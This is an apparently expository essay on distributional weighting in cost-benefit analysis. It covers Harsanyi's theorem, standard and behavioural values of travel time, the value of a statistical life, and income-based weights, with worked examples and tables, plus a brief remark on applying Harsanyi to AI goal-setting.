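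A coin example shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Adam and Eve could each receive some benefit. Under the first plan, both receive it if the coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. Under the second, only Adam receives it on heads and only Eve on tails. Each of them has an even chance under either plan and so is indifferent between the two, and the planner must be indifferent as well. Let the planner's utility be 0 if neither benefits, *a* if only Adam does and *e* if only Eve does. The second plan then has an average utility of (*a* + *e*)/2. The first plan must have the same average, so the outcome in which both benefit must be worth exactly *a* + *e*.

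A planner who cares about equality might reasonably prefer the plan that treats Adam and Eve alike, because it never leaves one of them with less than the other, while the alternative always does. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out such a preference. Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem are numbers economists construct to represent choices between risks, and they may not measure wellbeing. If they don't, adding them up is not the same as adding up wellbeing. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's main objections has an answer, but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

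The assumptions also don't determine *a* and *e*. The planner could set them equal or make one a hundred times the other, and the coin example would work just as well. The assumption about indifference alone would even allow a weight to be zero or negative. Economists can rule this out by also requiring the planner to prefer any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, but every set of positive weights meets that requirement.

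Choosing equal weights does not solve the problem either, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If an economist multiplies all of Eve's utilities by ten and divides her weight by ten, the planner ranks every option as before. Equal weights have no meaning until someone decides how to put Adam's and Eve's utilities on a common scale, which is the comparison that Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights were objective or a value judgement depended on how much factual information about the individuals was available.

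One appraiser might give everyone's wellbeing a weight of 1. Another might add up unweighted pounds, which amounts to weighting each person's wellbeing by 1/MU_i, where MU_i is the wellbeing person i gains from an extra pound. Both are computing a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, so his theorem gives no reason to prefer either, even when wellbeing is measured on a common scale.

The same gap appears when people apply the theorem to AI. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is a proposal to give an AI system the goals humanity would have if people knew more and had thought longer. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses a version of Harsanyi's assumptions to argue that such a system should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights appear in the result only as "some set of scalars", so the system's designers would still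 have to choose them.

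## The same value for everyone, or values that rise with income

When appraisers add up what people would pay, richer people's wellbeing gets more weight. The oldest practical correction is to value an hour of saved travel time the same for everyone. British appraisers have done this for commuting and leisure trips for decades, and most governments do something similar when they value the prevention of a death. The correction is appealing in large part because it needs no information about anybody's income. But income is not the only reason people would pay different amounts, and a single value removes the other differences too.

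### Three ways to value an hour

Ojeda-Cabral, Mackie and colleagues (2023), in *Audit of Distributional Weight Analysis*, list three positions that governments can take on the value of time:

- **One standard value.** Every traveller's hour counts the same. Transport economists call this an equity value.
- **Values adjusted for income.** The value differs between kinds of trip, but appraisers use what each traveller would pay if they had an average income.
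- **Behavioural values.** Appraisers use what travellers would actually pay, including any difference that comes from income.

The hurried commuter and the rich one from the earlier example would each pay £20 to save an hour, while an ordinary commuter would pay £10. The rich commuter would pay more than the ordinary one only because a pound matters half as much to him. In this example, all three travel equally far, and the ordinary and hurried commuters both have an average income.

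| | Ordinary commuter | Hurried commuter | Rich commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard value | £16.67 | £16.67 | £16.67 |
| Values adjusted for income | £10 | £20 | £10 |
| Behavioural values | £10 | £20 | £20 |

Appraisers rarely know what individual travellers earn. Börjesson and Eliasson (2019), in *Should values of time be differentiated?*, knew of no country that set its values of time directly by income. They list Sweden, Norway and New Zealand among the countries with behavioural values, which vary by mode, purpose or length of trip. Income still affects the result, because rich and poor people travel differently. Britain and Germany, by their account, use one value or very few for all private trips.

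Even the British values are not the same for everyone. Retired and unemployed people never commute, so on the 2014/15 figures an hour of travel time they save counts for less than half as much as an hour saved commuting. The older official values for the two kinds of trip differed by only about 13%.

### The case for social values

The main argument against behavioural values comes from a 1998 paper by Gálvez and Jara-Díaz, which Mackie and colleagues developed three years later. In the fraction that gives a traveller's own value of time, Gálvez and Jara-Díaz keep the top, the marginal utility of time, but replace the marginal utility of income with a figure common to everyone:

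social value of a person's time = marginal utility of that person's time / social utility of money

They calculate the social utility of money by averaging taxpayers' marginal utilities of income, weighted by each taxpayer's share of the tax bill. Suppose a pound adds 1 unit to a rich taxpayer's wellbeing and 2 units to a poor one's, and the rich one pays three quarters of the tax. The social utility of money is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.25 units per pound. If an hour adds 15 units to each person's wellbeing, the rich one would pay £15 for it and the poor one £7.50, but its social value is 15 ÷ 1.25, or £12, for both.

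The two values are equal only because the hour matters equally to both people. If the poor person were in a hurry and the hour added 30 units, its social value would be £24. Mackie and colleagues therefore rejected behavioural values but did not conclude that a single value must replace them. Researchers can try to find out whether an hour matters equally to different income groups. Mackie and colleagues kept one value for all modes on practical grounds, because they expected separate values to do more harm than good until surveys could distinguish the effect of travellers' incomes from the effect of a mode's comfort.

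British officials give a more political reason for using the same value for everyone, in guidance quoted by Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues. If values rose with income, investment would go to the areas and modes that richer people use. Poorer people, who may already find it harder to get around, would have less influence on what is built. The officials apply this reasoning to commuting and leisure trips. For business trips, appraisers use different values for different modes and distances because they assume the savings go to employers and eventually to the wider economy.

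Mackie and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this practice. Appraisers use an average value of time but enter fares and fuel costs at the amounts people actually pay. A poor passenger's hour is therefore marked up to the national average, while a pound off the same passenger's fare counts as one pound. Mackie and colleagues thought this mixture could be defended on pragmatic grounds but not conceptual ones.

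### Time that passengers would rather have as money

The mixture can produce strange results when people pay for the time they save. In *Developing a consistent cost-benefit framework for multi-modal transport appraisal*, a report to the British transport ministry, Sugden (1999) gives the example of a fast train from a city centre to an airport, with high fares and mostly rich passengers.

Suppose the train saves an hour compared with the coach and costs £15 more. (Sugden gives no figures, so these are invented.) A passenger who values an hour at £20 takes the train and is £5 better off. The operator loses £3 on each passenger and needs a subsidy to cover it, but the train reduces road congestion, which is worth £4 per passenger to other people. The total gain is £6 per passenger.

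If the appraiser instead uses a standard value of £11, the passenger appears to lose £4 by paying £15 for something worth £11, and the total becomes a loss of £3. The appraiser then rejects the train because it supposedly harms people who chose to take it. This is inconsistent with the passenger forecast in the same study, because forecasters use behavioural values to predict how many people will choose the train, while the appraiser uses the standard value and counts that choice as a mistake.

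Sugden thought two features of road appraisal had hidden the problem. Appraisers usually assumed that a new road would not change which trips people made, and drivers did not pay to use most roads. Neither is true of railways or toll roads. Sugden concluded that appraisers should give up standard values, because these values contradict a basic principle of cost-benefit analysis, which is to measure benefits by willingness to pay.

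The example is a good argument against adjusting only one side of a transaction, but it does not show that appraisers should ignore income. If a pound matters half as much to the passenger as to an average taxpayer, an appraiser could halve both the £20 and the £15, and the passenger would still gain £2.50. The apparent loss arose from marking down the time but not the fare. One attraction of distributional weights is that they apply to all of a person's gains and losses.

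The problem also arises with poor passengers, when the standard value is higher than what they would pay. Suppose bus passengers value an hour at £5, and a new bus lane would cost the public £8 for each hour it saves them. The lane easily passes appraisal at an official value of £11. But the transport authority could spend the same £8 on lower fares, which the passengers would prefer because £8 is worth more to them than an hour. Börjesson and Eliasson use an example of this kind, and Dekker and colleagues describe a similar choice for a low-income housing estate, between a bus lane and a tram that is faster but has more expensive tickets. An appraiser who uses the standard value overstates how much residents gain from the tram's speed, and may recommend the tram when they would rather have the cheaper bus.

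This objection holds only if the authority can lower fares. If the same passengers were drivers on an untolled road, the authority would have no charge to reduce. It could build the road or spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on people who are better off. Suppose the drivers have half the average income and the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.3, as HM Treasury assumes. An extra pound then adds about 2.5 times as much to their wellbeing as to an average taxpayer's. Saving them an hour they value at £5 is therefore worth about £12 in an average taxpayer's money, so spending £8 to save it raises total wellbeing. Giving them the £8 in cash would raise it further, but road-building agencies don't usually make cash payments.

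Britain has kept standard values of time even where drivers pay to use a road. When planners study a road charge, they divide drivers into three income groups with different values of time, because a single value would poorly predict who pays the charge and who avoids it. They then appraise the result with the standard value. Dekker and colleagues note that the national studies of 2003 and 2015 both recommended values that vary with income for large projects and projects involving charges, and that the government adopted neither recommendation.

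### Whom a standard value favours

A standard value of time prevents the rich commuter's hour from counting for more than the ordinary commuter's. It also prevents the hurried commuter's hour from counting for more, even though the hurried commuter has no more money than the ordinary one. In *On Using Standard Values of Time in Project Appraisal*, Rizzi and Steimetz work out what weights on wellbeing a standard value implies.

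If a saved hour adds θ units to a person's wellbeing and an appraiser records the same benefit V whoever saves it, each unit of wellbeing counts as V/θ. The weight is therefore largest for people who gain least from an hour. Suppose an hour adds 20 units to a hurried commuter's wellbeing and 10 to an ordinary commuter's. A project that saves hurried commuters 100 hours adds 2,000 units, and one that saves ordinary commuters 110 hours adds 1,100. An appraiser who uses a standard value prefers the second project because it saves more hours.

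Rizzi and Steimetz also ask what happens if the appraiser applies these weights to the taxes that pay for the project as well as to the time it saves. Take two people who would pay £20 and £5 to save an hour and who pay equal taxes. Their average value of time is £12.50. But if their hours count equally, a pound of tax is worth a twentieth of an hour to the first person and a fifth to the second. The average is an eighth of an hour, which makes an hour worth £8. An appraiser who uses £12.50 is applying different weights to people's time and their money. Rizzi and Steimetz do not recommend £8 either, because it would still favour people who care little about time.

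They prefer the income-adjusted position, in which each person's marginal utility of time is divided by an average marginal utility of income. This treats rich and ordinary commuters alike without lowering the value placed on a hurried commuter's time. They extend the argument to clean air, for which richer people may pay more. A standard value would stop appraisers from favouring rich districts, but it could also favour people who benefit little from clean air over those who benefit most, such as people with asthma.

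Rizzi and Steimetz believe that ordinary travel demand studies contain everything the adjustment requires. That seems optimistic, since the British researchers could not separate the effect of the bus itself from the effect of who rides it, even after adjusting for income. An appraiser who adjusts using poor data on income may leave some of the advantage of richer travellers in place and treat it as a difference in preferences.

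### When behavioural values might be right

Börjesson and Eliasson reject using a single standard value in every setting. They point out that even one person's value of time varies. The same woman may care more about delays on her morning drive to work than on a Saturday bus trip to a museum. In their view, appraisers should generally keep behavioural values, rather than adjust them for income, if either of two conditions holds.

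One condition is that the government can change what travellers pay, as with the bus passengers who would prefer lower fares. This also covers improvements that passengers must fund through higher fares. If they would pay £5 to save an hour and the fare increase costs them £8, the improvement makes them worse off, whatever the national average is. Börjesson and Eliasson think this condition often holds because many governments set bus fares, road charges or fuel taxes, although such controls are usually crude.

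The other condition is that the benefit ends up with somebody other than the traveller. Suppose a faster road makes a district more attractive to people who would pay £10 to save an hour. Competition between tenants may raise rents until the landlords receive the whole £10. Valuing the hour at a higher standard value would then overstate the landlords' gain, and the tenants gain nothing. Raising a poor traveller's value was meant to give that traveller's benefit its proper weight, which makes little sense if a landlord receives the money. If the landlord is richer than the average taxpayer, the £10 adds less to total wellbeing than it would if the average taxpayer received it.

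It is hard to tell how often this happens. Börjesson and Eliasson cite many studies showing that land values rise near new transport links. Mackie and colleagues thought that people mostly keep the time they save on leisure trips, while some of the benefit to commuters may pass to landlords through rents or to employers through wages. Batley and colleagues recently tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes from British travellers to others, but could not produce figures that appraisers could use. Börjesson and Eliasson accept that few real decisions fit their cases neatly, but on balance they lean towards behavioural values.

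They also argue that the choice makes less difference than people suppose. Using survey answers from 2008, they calculated what Swedish travellers would pay with their own incomes and with an average income. Switching to the average income made the most difference for short non-work bus trips, an 18% increase, and for commuting by car, a 10% reduction. Most other changes were modest, even though long-distance drivers earned almost twice as much on average as people on short bus trips. In earlier work with Lundberg, they found that adjusting for income hardly changed the ranking of Swedish transport projects.

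Sweden has unusually small differences in income, as Börjesson and Eliasson acknowledge, so the result may not carry over to other countries. A more basic problem is that the changes were small partly because the amounts Swedish travellers would pay rose slowly with income, with an income elasticity of 0.5 for car drivers and 0.17 for long-distance public transport. To make the adjustment, Börjesson and Eliasson assumed that an hour matters equally to rich and poor travellers, so they took this slow rise as a measure of how fast the marginal utility of income falls.

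According to Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues, officials at the Department for Transport objected to this because HM Treasury assumes that the value of an extra pound falls much faster as income rises. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a pound matters about 1.4 times as much to a traveller with half the average income as to someone on the average income. With HM Treasury's elasticity of 1.3, the ratio is about 2.5.

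If HM Treasury is right about how much a pound matters to people with different incomes, and the Swedish drivers' answers are accurate, then an hour doesn't matter equally to everyone. It would add about 1.7 times as much to the wellbeing of a driver with half the average income as to that of an average driver, so even a standard value would give the poorer driver's hour too little weight. The Swedish answers show how much people would pay, but not how much a pound matters to a rich or poor driver.

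### One value for preventing a death

Appraisers face the same choice when a project changes people's risk of dying. Sugden recounts that in 1988 the British government decided to value the prevention of a road death at £500,000, in 1987 prices. The sum covered lost output, medical costs and "human costs", meaning pain, grief and suffering. It was a rough compromise, informed by surveys of willingness to pay but not taken from any single study. Officials then raised it each year in line with national income per head. Richer generations therefore got a higher value, but within any year the value was the same for rich and poor people.

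If appraisers used separate values, the differences could be large. Suppose a crash barrier would cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 in a town of 100,000 people. If residents would pay £30 each in a rich town and £10 each in a poor one, the value of a statistical life is £3 million in the rich town and £1 million in the poor one. A barrier costing £1.5 million would then pass a cost-benefit test only in the rich town. With a national value of £2 million, it would pass in both.

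The poor town's residents may not welcome this. If they have to pay for the barrier themselves, each pays £15 for something they value at £10, and they might rather spend the money on food or heating. A uniform value makes them buy more safety than they would choose. It can also deny the rich town protection, because a better barrier costing £2.5 million fails the cost-benefit test at the national value, although the residents would pay £3 million for it.

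As with the bus lane, the strength of the objection depends on who pays. When a safety rule raises the price of every new car, poor buyers pay for protection they might have declined. When national taxpayers fund the barrier, the poor town's residents are better off with it. They would prefer the £15 each in cash, but the government usually offers only the barrier or nothing. Many people also think a government should protect its citizens' lives equally, whatever they would pay, and willingness-to-pay surveys aren't designed to measure that belief.

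Whether uniform or not, the value applies only while nobody knows who will die. Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, illustrates this with a bridge, adapting an example by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose 10,000 people want a bridge and know that building it will kill one of them, each with an equal chance. If each would accept the risk for £100 and each survivor would gain £150 from the bridge, the benefits come to about £1.5 million and the cost of the risk to £1 million, so everyone agrees to build it. The bridge would still kill one person if they knew in advance who it would be, but that person might refuse any sum, and the survivors could not compensate them.

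### Counting in years of life

An appraiser could avoid putting money values on health by expressing everything, including costs, in years of life. Hammitt shows that the choice of unit, or numeraire, can reverse the ranking of two policies, although many economists regard it as a matter of convenience.

Suppose a society has two members, one poor and one rich. The poor person would pay £20,000 for an extra year of life, and the rich person would pay £80,000. Policy A gives the poor person three more years, and policy B gives the rich person one. Either policy costs each of them £35,000. The example uses Hammitt's structure with invented numbers. The table also includes a standard value of £50,000 a year, the average of the two people's values.

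| How the appraiser counts | Net benefit of policy A | Net benefit of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds, using each person's own value | −£10,000 | +£10,000 |
| Years of life, using each person's own value | +0.8 years | −1.2 years |
| Pounds, using one standard value | +£80,000 | −£20,000 |

The first two rows use the same preferences. Measured in pounds, policy B passes because the rich person would pay more for one year of life than the poor person would for three. Measured in years, £35,000 is worth 1.75 years of life to the poor person and less than half a year to the rich person. Policy A passes because the three years it adds exceed these two amounts combined.

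With the standard value, the appraiser counts years equally and pounds equally. Hammitt describes a similar combination in health economics, where analysts count a healthy year the same whoever lives it and a pound of cost the same whoever pays. The combination favours policy A in this example, but it leaves out how much harder it is for the poor person to pay £35,000.

Hammitt sees one reason to prefer money to years as a measure. In the compensation test, the winners hypothetically pay the losers, and people can transfer money much more easily than health. Someone who rejects that test has little reason to think money is more neutral.

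Counting in years also gives less weight to older people, since they usually have fewer years left to lose. In the early 2000s, an alternative analysis of a clean-air proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency valued deaths among people over 70 at 37% less than deaths among younger adults. The agency relied on survey evidence that older people would pay less to reduce their risk. Opponents called this a "senior discount", groups representing older people protested, and in 2003 the agency's head said it would stop making the adjustment. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues quote Hammitt's observation that American attempts to vary the value by income have met similar opposition.

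The protesters had a reasonable point, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much an older person's life matters. A retired person with little income may offer less for safety than a working person but care about it just as much. Using one value for every death is not neutral either, because it treats a safety measure that gives a frail person a few more months as equal to one that gives a child seventy more years.

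### Deaths in rich and poor countries

The fiercest dispute over the value of a statistical life was about differences between countries. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, was completing a report with a chapter on the social costs of climate change. The chapter, written by a team led by the British economist David Pearce, reviewed studies that put a price on the damage, including deaths. Those studies valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor country at a tenth of that or less.

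Campaigners, notably Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute in London, attacked the figures, as did delegates from developing countries, including India. They objected that the chapter treated the lives of poor people as worth less than those of rich people, and that this made climate change look less costly because many of the expected deaths were in poor countries. Pearce and his colleagues replied that the numbers measured what people would pay for small reductions in risk, rather than a person's worth, and that what people would pay depends on what they can afford. The group refused to change the chapter, and the panel published it. But governments had to approve the summary for policymakers, and they used it to state that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or how to add them up across countries.

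Pearce's defence is correct about what the figures measure but much less convincing as a reason for adding them up. When a government in a poor country spends its own citizens' taxes, a low value may protect them from paying for safety at the expense of food or schools. Analysts who appraise health and safety programmes within poor countries still commonly scale the value to local incomes for this reason. Climate change is different because much of the harm to poor countries comes from emissions in richer ones. The people at risk are not choosing between safety and other things they could buy with the same money, so the argument that a high value would make them overspend on safety doesn't apply.

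Adding the two figures also assumes that a dollar matters equally in both countries. Suppose people in one country have fifteen times the income of people in another, and would pay fifteen times as much to reduce their risk of death. If the marginal utility of income is inversely proportional to income, a dollar matters fifteen times as much in the poor country, and correcting for this difference gives a death the same value in both places. If the elasticity of marginal utility is instead 1.3, the figure HM Treasury uses, a death in the poor country would count for more than twice as much as one in the rich country.

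## How distributional weights are calculated

A standard value corrects for income in one part of an appraisal, such as travel time or the risk of death, and leaves fares, taxes and everything else in unweighted pounds. A *distributional weight* is a multiplier, based on a person's income, that an appraiser applies to all of that person's gains and losses in money. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to say how quickly the value of a pound falls as income rises and what a weighted total measures.

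### The formula

Economists usually assume that everyone gets wellbeing from income in the same way:

wellbeing = Y^(1 − mu) / (1 − mu)

Here Y is the person's income and mu is the elasticity of marginal utility. (If mu is exactly 1, economists use the logarithm of Y instead.) The slope of this curve is the marginal utility of income:

marginal utility of income = Y^(−mu)

A 1% rise in income then lowers marginal utility by about mu per cent at any starting income. Economists like this curve partly because a single number, mu, describes it.

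Because the unit of wellbeing is arbitrary, appraisers divide each person's marginal utility by the marginal utility at some reference income, usually the median, so that the unit cancels:

weight = (reference income / own income)^mu

If mu is 1.3, a person on half the reference income gets a weight of 2.46 (2^1.3), and a person on twice the reference income gets a weight of 0.41 (0.5^1.3).

In *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson calculate weights for each fifth of the population from World Bank data on income shares within countries, with mu set at 1.5. The table shows their weights for high-income countries beside the weights that the same income shares produce when mu is 1.3.

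| Fifth of the population | Share of all income | Weight, mu = 1.3 | Weight, mu = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 7.7% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Second | 12.8% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 17.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 22.5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Richest | 40.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The weights become more extreme near the ends of the income distribution. With mu at 1.61, Acland and Greenberg give an American household at the tenth percentile a weight of about 7, and one at the ninety-ninth a weight of 0.04. The weight has no upper limit as income approaches zero, so in their applied work they keep every weight between 0.5 and 5.

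The formula is also accurate only for small gains and losses. If a household on £20,000 loses half its income, each pound lost hurts more than the one before. With a reference income of £40,000 and mu at 1.3, the average weight over the whole loss is about 3.8, compared with 2.46 for the first pound.

### An hour saved at three incomes

Suppose a traveller on £40,000, the reference income, would pay £10 to save an hour, and the value of time rises with income at an elasticity of 0.4. A traveller on £20,000 would then pay £10 × (1/2)^0.4, or £7.58. Multiplying this by the weight of 2.46 gives a weighted value of £18.66.

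| Income | Would pay for an hour | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £7.58 | 2.46 | £18.66 |
| £40,000 | £10.00 | 1.00 | £10.00 |
| £80,000 | £13.20 | 0.41 | £5.36 |

The poorer traveller's weighted hour is worth more than the richer travellers' because her lower income reduces what she would pay to save an hour by only a quarter, while under the formula each pound matters about two and a half times as much to her. If the value of time rose with income at an elasticity of 1.3, the two effects would cancel and every weighted hour would be worth £10.

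American officials assumed a cancellation of this kind for deaths when they exempted the value of a statistical life from the distributional weights they recommended in 2023. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not …*, objects that the evidence on how much willingness to pay for safety rises with income does not support this assumption.

Appraisers should not apply these weights to a standard value. Valuing everyone's hour at £10 already raises the poorer traveller's hour from £7.58, so multiplying that by 2.46 to get £24.62 corrects for her income twice. Ferranna and colleagues therefore tell analysts who start from standard values to replace them with values that vary by income before weighting.

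### Where 1.3 comes from

The British figure comes from Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008). They used surveys from many countries in which people rated their happiness or life satisfaction on a numerical scale, and estimated how quickly the ratings rose with income. The average elasticity was 1.26, which the government rounds to 1.3. At 1.26, raising someone's income from £40,000 to £80,000 costs twice as much as raising it from £20,000 to £40,000 but adds about a sixth less wellbeing.

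This method works only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing, and if rich and poor people use the scale in the same way. For example, if people at 8 out of 10 are reluctant to give a 9, researchers may conclude that money has stopped helping them when it hasn't.

Most researchers infer mu from behaviour instead. Acland and Greenberg reviewed 1,711 estimates from 158 studies of Britain and the United States, and found an average of 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. Most of the studies examine how households change their spending plans when interest rates change. If an extra pound matters much less to people when they already have plenty, they will want to keep their spending steady, so a higher interest rate will lead them to postpone little of it. In the usual model, mu is 1 divided by the size of this response. If a rise of one percentage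 point in the interest rate makes spending grow 0.62 percentage points faster, mu is 1/0.62, or about 1.6.

The individual estimates vary widely. Among those based on spending over time, 14% are negative, which would mean that a pound matters more to the rich, and 26% are above 5. The average is 1.7 for American studies and 1.3 for British ones. It is 1.9 for older studies and 1.1 for those published since 2000. Acland and Greenberg analysed these differences together and found that none was statistically significant. They believe the overall range is narrow enough for economists to agree on a set of weights.

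Small differences in mu can change the weights a lot, because mu is an exponent. In the high-income countries in the table, the richest fifth have about five times the income of the poorest fifth. A pound to the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as a pound to the richest if mu is 1.2, and 27 times as much if mu is 2.0.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes a more basic objection. People's choices show which option they prefer but not how much better it is for them. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed income of £40,000 and an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000. An economist who infers wellbeing from this choice will conclude that going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds as much wellbeing as going from £40,000 to £80,000, so mu is 1. But the person could make the same choice if every pound added equally to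 their wellbeing and they disliked gambling with it. Hammitt also objects to inferring wellbeing from how people spread their spending over time, since they may want steady spending for its own sake.

Some philosophers and economists, including John Broome and Matthew Adler, avoid the difficulty by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing. Economists can then infer mu from the choice between incomes, but no observation can confirm the assumption. Acland and Greenberg treat the choice of mu as a technical question for economists, while Hammitt concludes that someone has to judge it. Hammitt seems to be right about the logic, because more studies of saving would make the average more precise without showing that it measures wellbeing. Leaving pounds unweighted doesn't avoid the judgement either, since it amounts to setting mu at zero.

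### Extra priority for the worse off

Acland and Greenberg call the weights described so far *utility weights*. They convert pounds into wellbeing and then count everyone's wellbeing equally. Prioritarians believe that a gain in wellbeing also matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and an *equity weight* adds this priority. Under a common prioritarian rule, an appraiser multiplies the two:

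weight = (reference income / own income)^mu × (reference wellbeing / own wellbeing)^gamma

Gamma sets how much extra priority worse-off people receive. When gamma is 0, the second factor equals 1 and doesn't affect the weight. If the traveller on £20,000 has half the wellbeing of someone on the reference income, her weight is 2.46 when gamma is 0, 4.92 when it is 1, and 9.85 when it is 2.

Prioritarian weights, unlike utility weights, depend on where zero wellbeing is, because without a zero the appraiser can't say that one person has "half the wellbeing" of another. The curve at the start of this section gives only negative numbers when mu is above 1, and putting those into the prioritarian formula would give poor people less priority. Ferranna and colleagues set the zero at an income of $1 a day, which they assume is so low that a person would be indifferent between living and dying. They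 also measure wellbeing over a whole lifetime, so people who can expect shorter or less healthy lives get larger weights.

For people under 20 in the poorest fifth of a low-income country, the utility weight is 3.4. The full weight is 7.2 when gamma is 1 and 15.6 when gamma is 2. In a high-income country, the corresponding weights are 3.3, 3.7 and 4.2. Extra priority makes much less difference there because even the poorest fifth are far from the zero point.

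These figures are based on the life a person can expect. An appraiser can instead use the life each person would actually have without the policy, so a child who would die young counts as very badly off. In the poorest fifth of a low-income country, that child's weight is 21.9 with gamma at 1 and 142.6 with gamma at 2. People disagree about giving the young such priority. Hammitt describes a survey that asked 2,000 French residents how to allocate a treatment between a younger and an older patient, when it would extend either patient's life by the same amount. About half chose the younger patient, a third treated the two equally and a fifth chose the older one.

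Acland and Greenberg want analysts to use utility weights but not equity weights, because they think elected officials should decide how much priority the worse off receive. They also warn that an equity-weighted total can hide what a policy does. In their example, one policy adds 100 units to the wellbeing of the rich and takes 25 from the poor, and another takes 100 from the rich and gives 75 to the poor. If the poor have an equity weight of 2, both policies score 50.

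They suggest telling the decision maker the equity weight at which each policy breaks even. For the policy that benefits the rich, that weight is 4, so a minister should reject it only if they think wellbeing matters more than four times as much when it goes to the poor. The policy that benefits the poor breaks even at 1.33. A minister can probably judge whether the weight should be above 4 more easily than they can choose a value for gamma.

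### Four ways to prevent 300 deaths

Ferranna and colleagues illustrate the effect of weights using four hypothetical policies in a low-income country of 30 million people. Each policy costs $100 million and prevents 300 deaths among people under 20. The policies differ only in whose deaths they prevent and who pays. The researchers calculate the weighted totals using utility weights with mu set to 1.5.

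| Policy | Deaths prevented, from poorest fifth to richest | Who pays | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 in each fifth | Everyone pays the same | $67.8m | −$8.9m |
| B | 60 in each fifth | In proportion to income | $67.8m | $51.0m |
| C | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | Everyone pays the same | $17.1m | $9.5m |
| D | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | In proportion to income | $17.1m | $69.4m |

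Without weights, policies A and B tie because the total doesn't depend on who pays. Policies C and D score lower because they prevent more deaths among the poor and fewer among the rich. The example assumes that what people would pay for safety is proportional to income, so preventing a young person's death counts for about $185,000 in the poorest fifth and $1.3 million in the richest. If the analyst used one value for all young people, the four unweighted totals would be identical.

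The weights reverse the order of the values, so that preventing a death counts as about $620,000 in the poorest fifth and $230,000 in the richest. They also change the cost, so that $100 million counts as $135 million when everyone pays an equal amount and $75 million when people pay in proportion to income. This $60 million difference is over three times the $18 million added by preventing more deaths among the poor, so Policy A fails because of how the government pays for it.

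All the prioritarian versions that Ferranna and colleagues calculate also rank policy D first, but whether policy A is worth having depends on the version. With gamma at 1, policy A's total is −$43.6 million when the weights reflect the lives people can expect, and $453.9 million when they reflect the lives people would actually have.

### Hours and years of life as hidden weights

An appraiser who counts in hours or years of life to avoid choosing mu is still applying weights, because each numeraire implies its own. That is why Hammitt could reverse the ranking of two health policies by counting in years instead of pounds.

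To convert a person's gains from pounds into hours, the appraiser divides them by what that person would pay for an hour. The traveller on £20,000 would pay £7.58 and the traveller on £40,000 would pay £10, so a pound is worth 1.32 times as many hours to the poorer traveller (10/7.58). Setting mu at 0.4, the income elasticity of the value of time, would give her the same distributional weight relative to the richer traveller. Similarly, if the value of a year of life is proportional to income, counting gains in years of life gives the same weights as setting mu at 1.

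Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) argue in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that an unweighted total in any unit is likely to be unfair to people who have little of what the unit measures. Counting in money favours the rich, and counting in hours favours people with time to spare. Suppose the ordinary commuter and the hurried one would each pay £20 for a quieter street. The ordinary commuter values an hour at £10, so the quieter street is worth two hours to him. The hurried commuter values an hour at £20, so it is worth only one hour to her. An appraiser who counts in hours therefore gives her preference for quiet half as much weight as his.

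Using a different unit also doesn't remove the contradictions that Scitovsky found, in which a change and its reversal both pass. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that a series of three changes can pass even his stricter double test and still end where it began. Giving each person a fixed weight doesn't prevent such circles. To prevent them, the weights have to change with people's circumstances and come from a single social welfare function.

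### Ranking projects and deciding whether to build one

Viscusi uses the American formula, which sets mu at 1.4, and a median income of $75,000 to calculate that a $25,000 house would count as $116,400 if its owners earned $25,000 a year, while a million-dollar house would count as $27,000 if its owners earned a million. An official using these figures could spend up to $116,400 to protect the cheaper house. Viscusi points out that the owners and whoever pays would both be better off if the owners received, say, $70,700 in cash instead. The American government revoked the guidance in 2025.

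The dispute is partly about whether a weighted total such as $116,400 is still an amount of money. Acland and Greenberg interpret it as what people would pay if everyone had the median income. This is hard to reconcile with the travel example, where the traveller on £20,000 has a weighted value of £18.66 but travellers on the median income of £40,000 would pay only £10. The interpretation works only if an hour matters more to her than to them, and would still matter more if her income doubled.

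A safer reading is that a weighted dollar stands for the wellbeing that one dollar adds at the reference income. On this reading, $116,400 means that the owners would lose as much wellbeing from losing the house as many median households would lose in total from sharing a bill for that amount. Even this is rough, since losing a year's income is not a small change. Spending up to $116,400 of those households' taxes to prevent the loss could then raise total wellbeing, even if giving cash instead would raise it more.

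Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, discuss rich and poor American communities that apply for federal money to protect themselves from floods and other disasters. Suppose one levee would bring $10.5 million in benefits to households earning $150,000 a year, and another would bring $9 million to households earning $50,000. If mu is 1, an appraiser can weight each dollar by 1/income. The first levee then scores 10,500,000/150,000, or 70, and the second scores 9,000,000/50,000, or 180. Whether these weighted totals can show that either levee is worth building depends on how the appraiser treats the cost.

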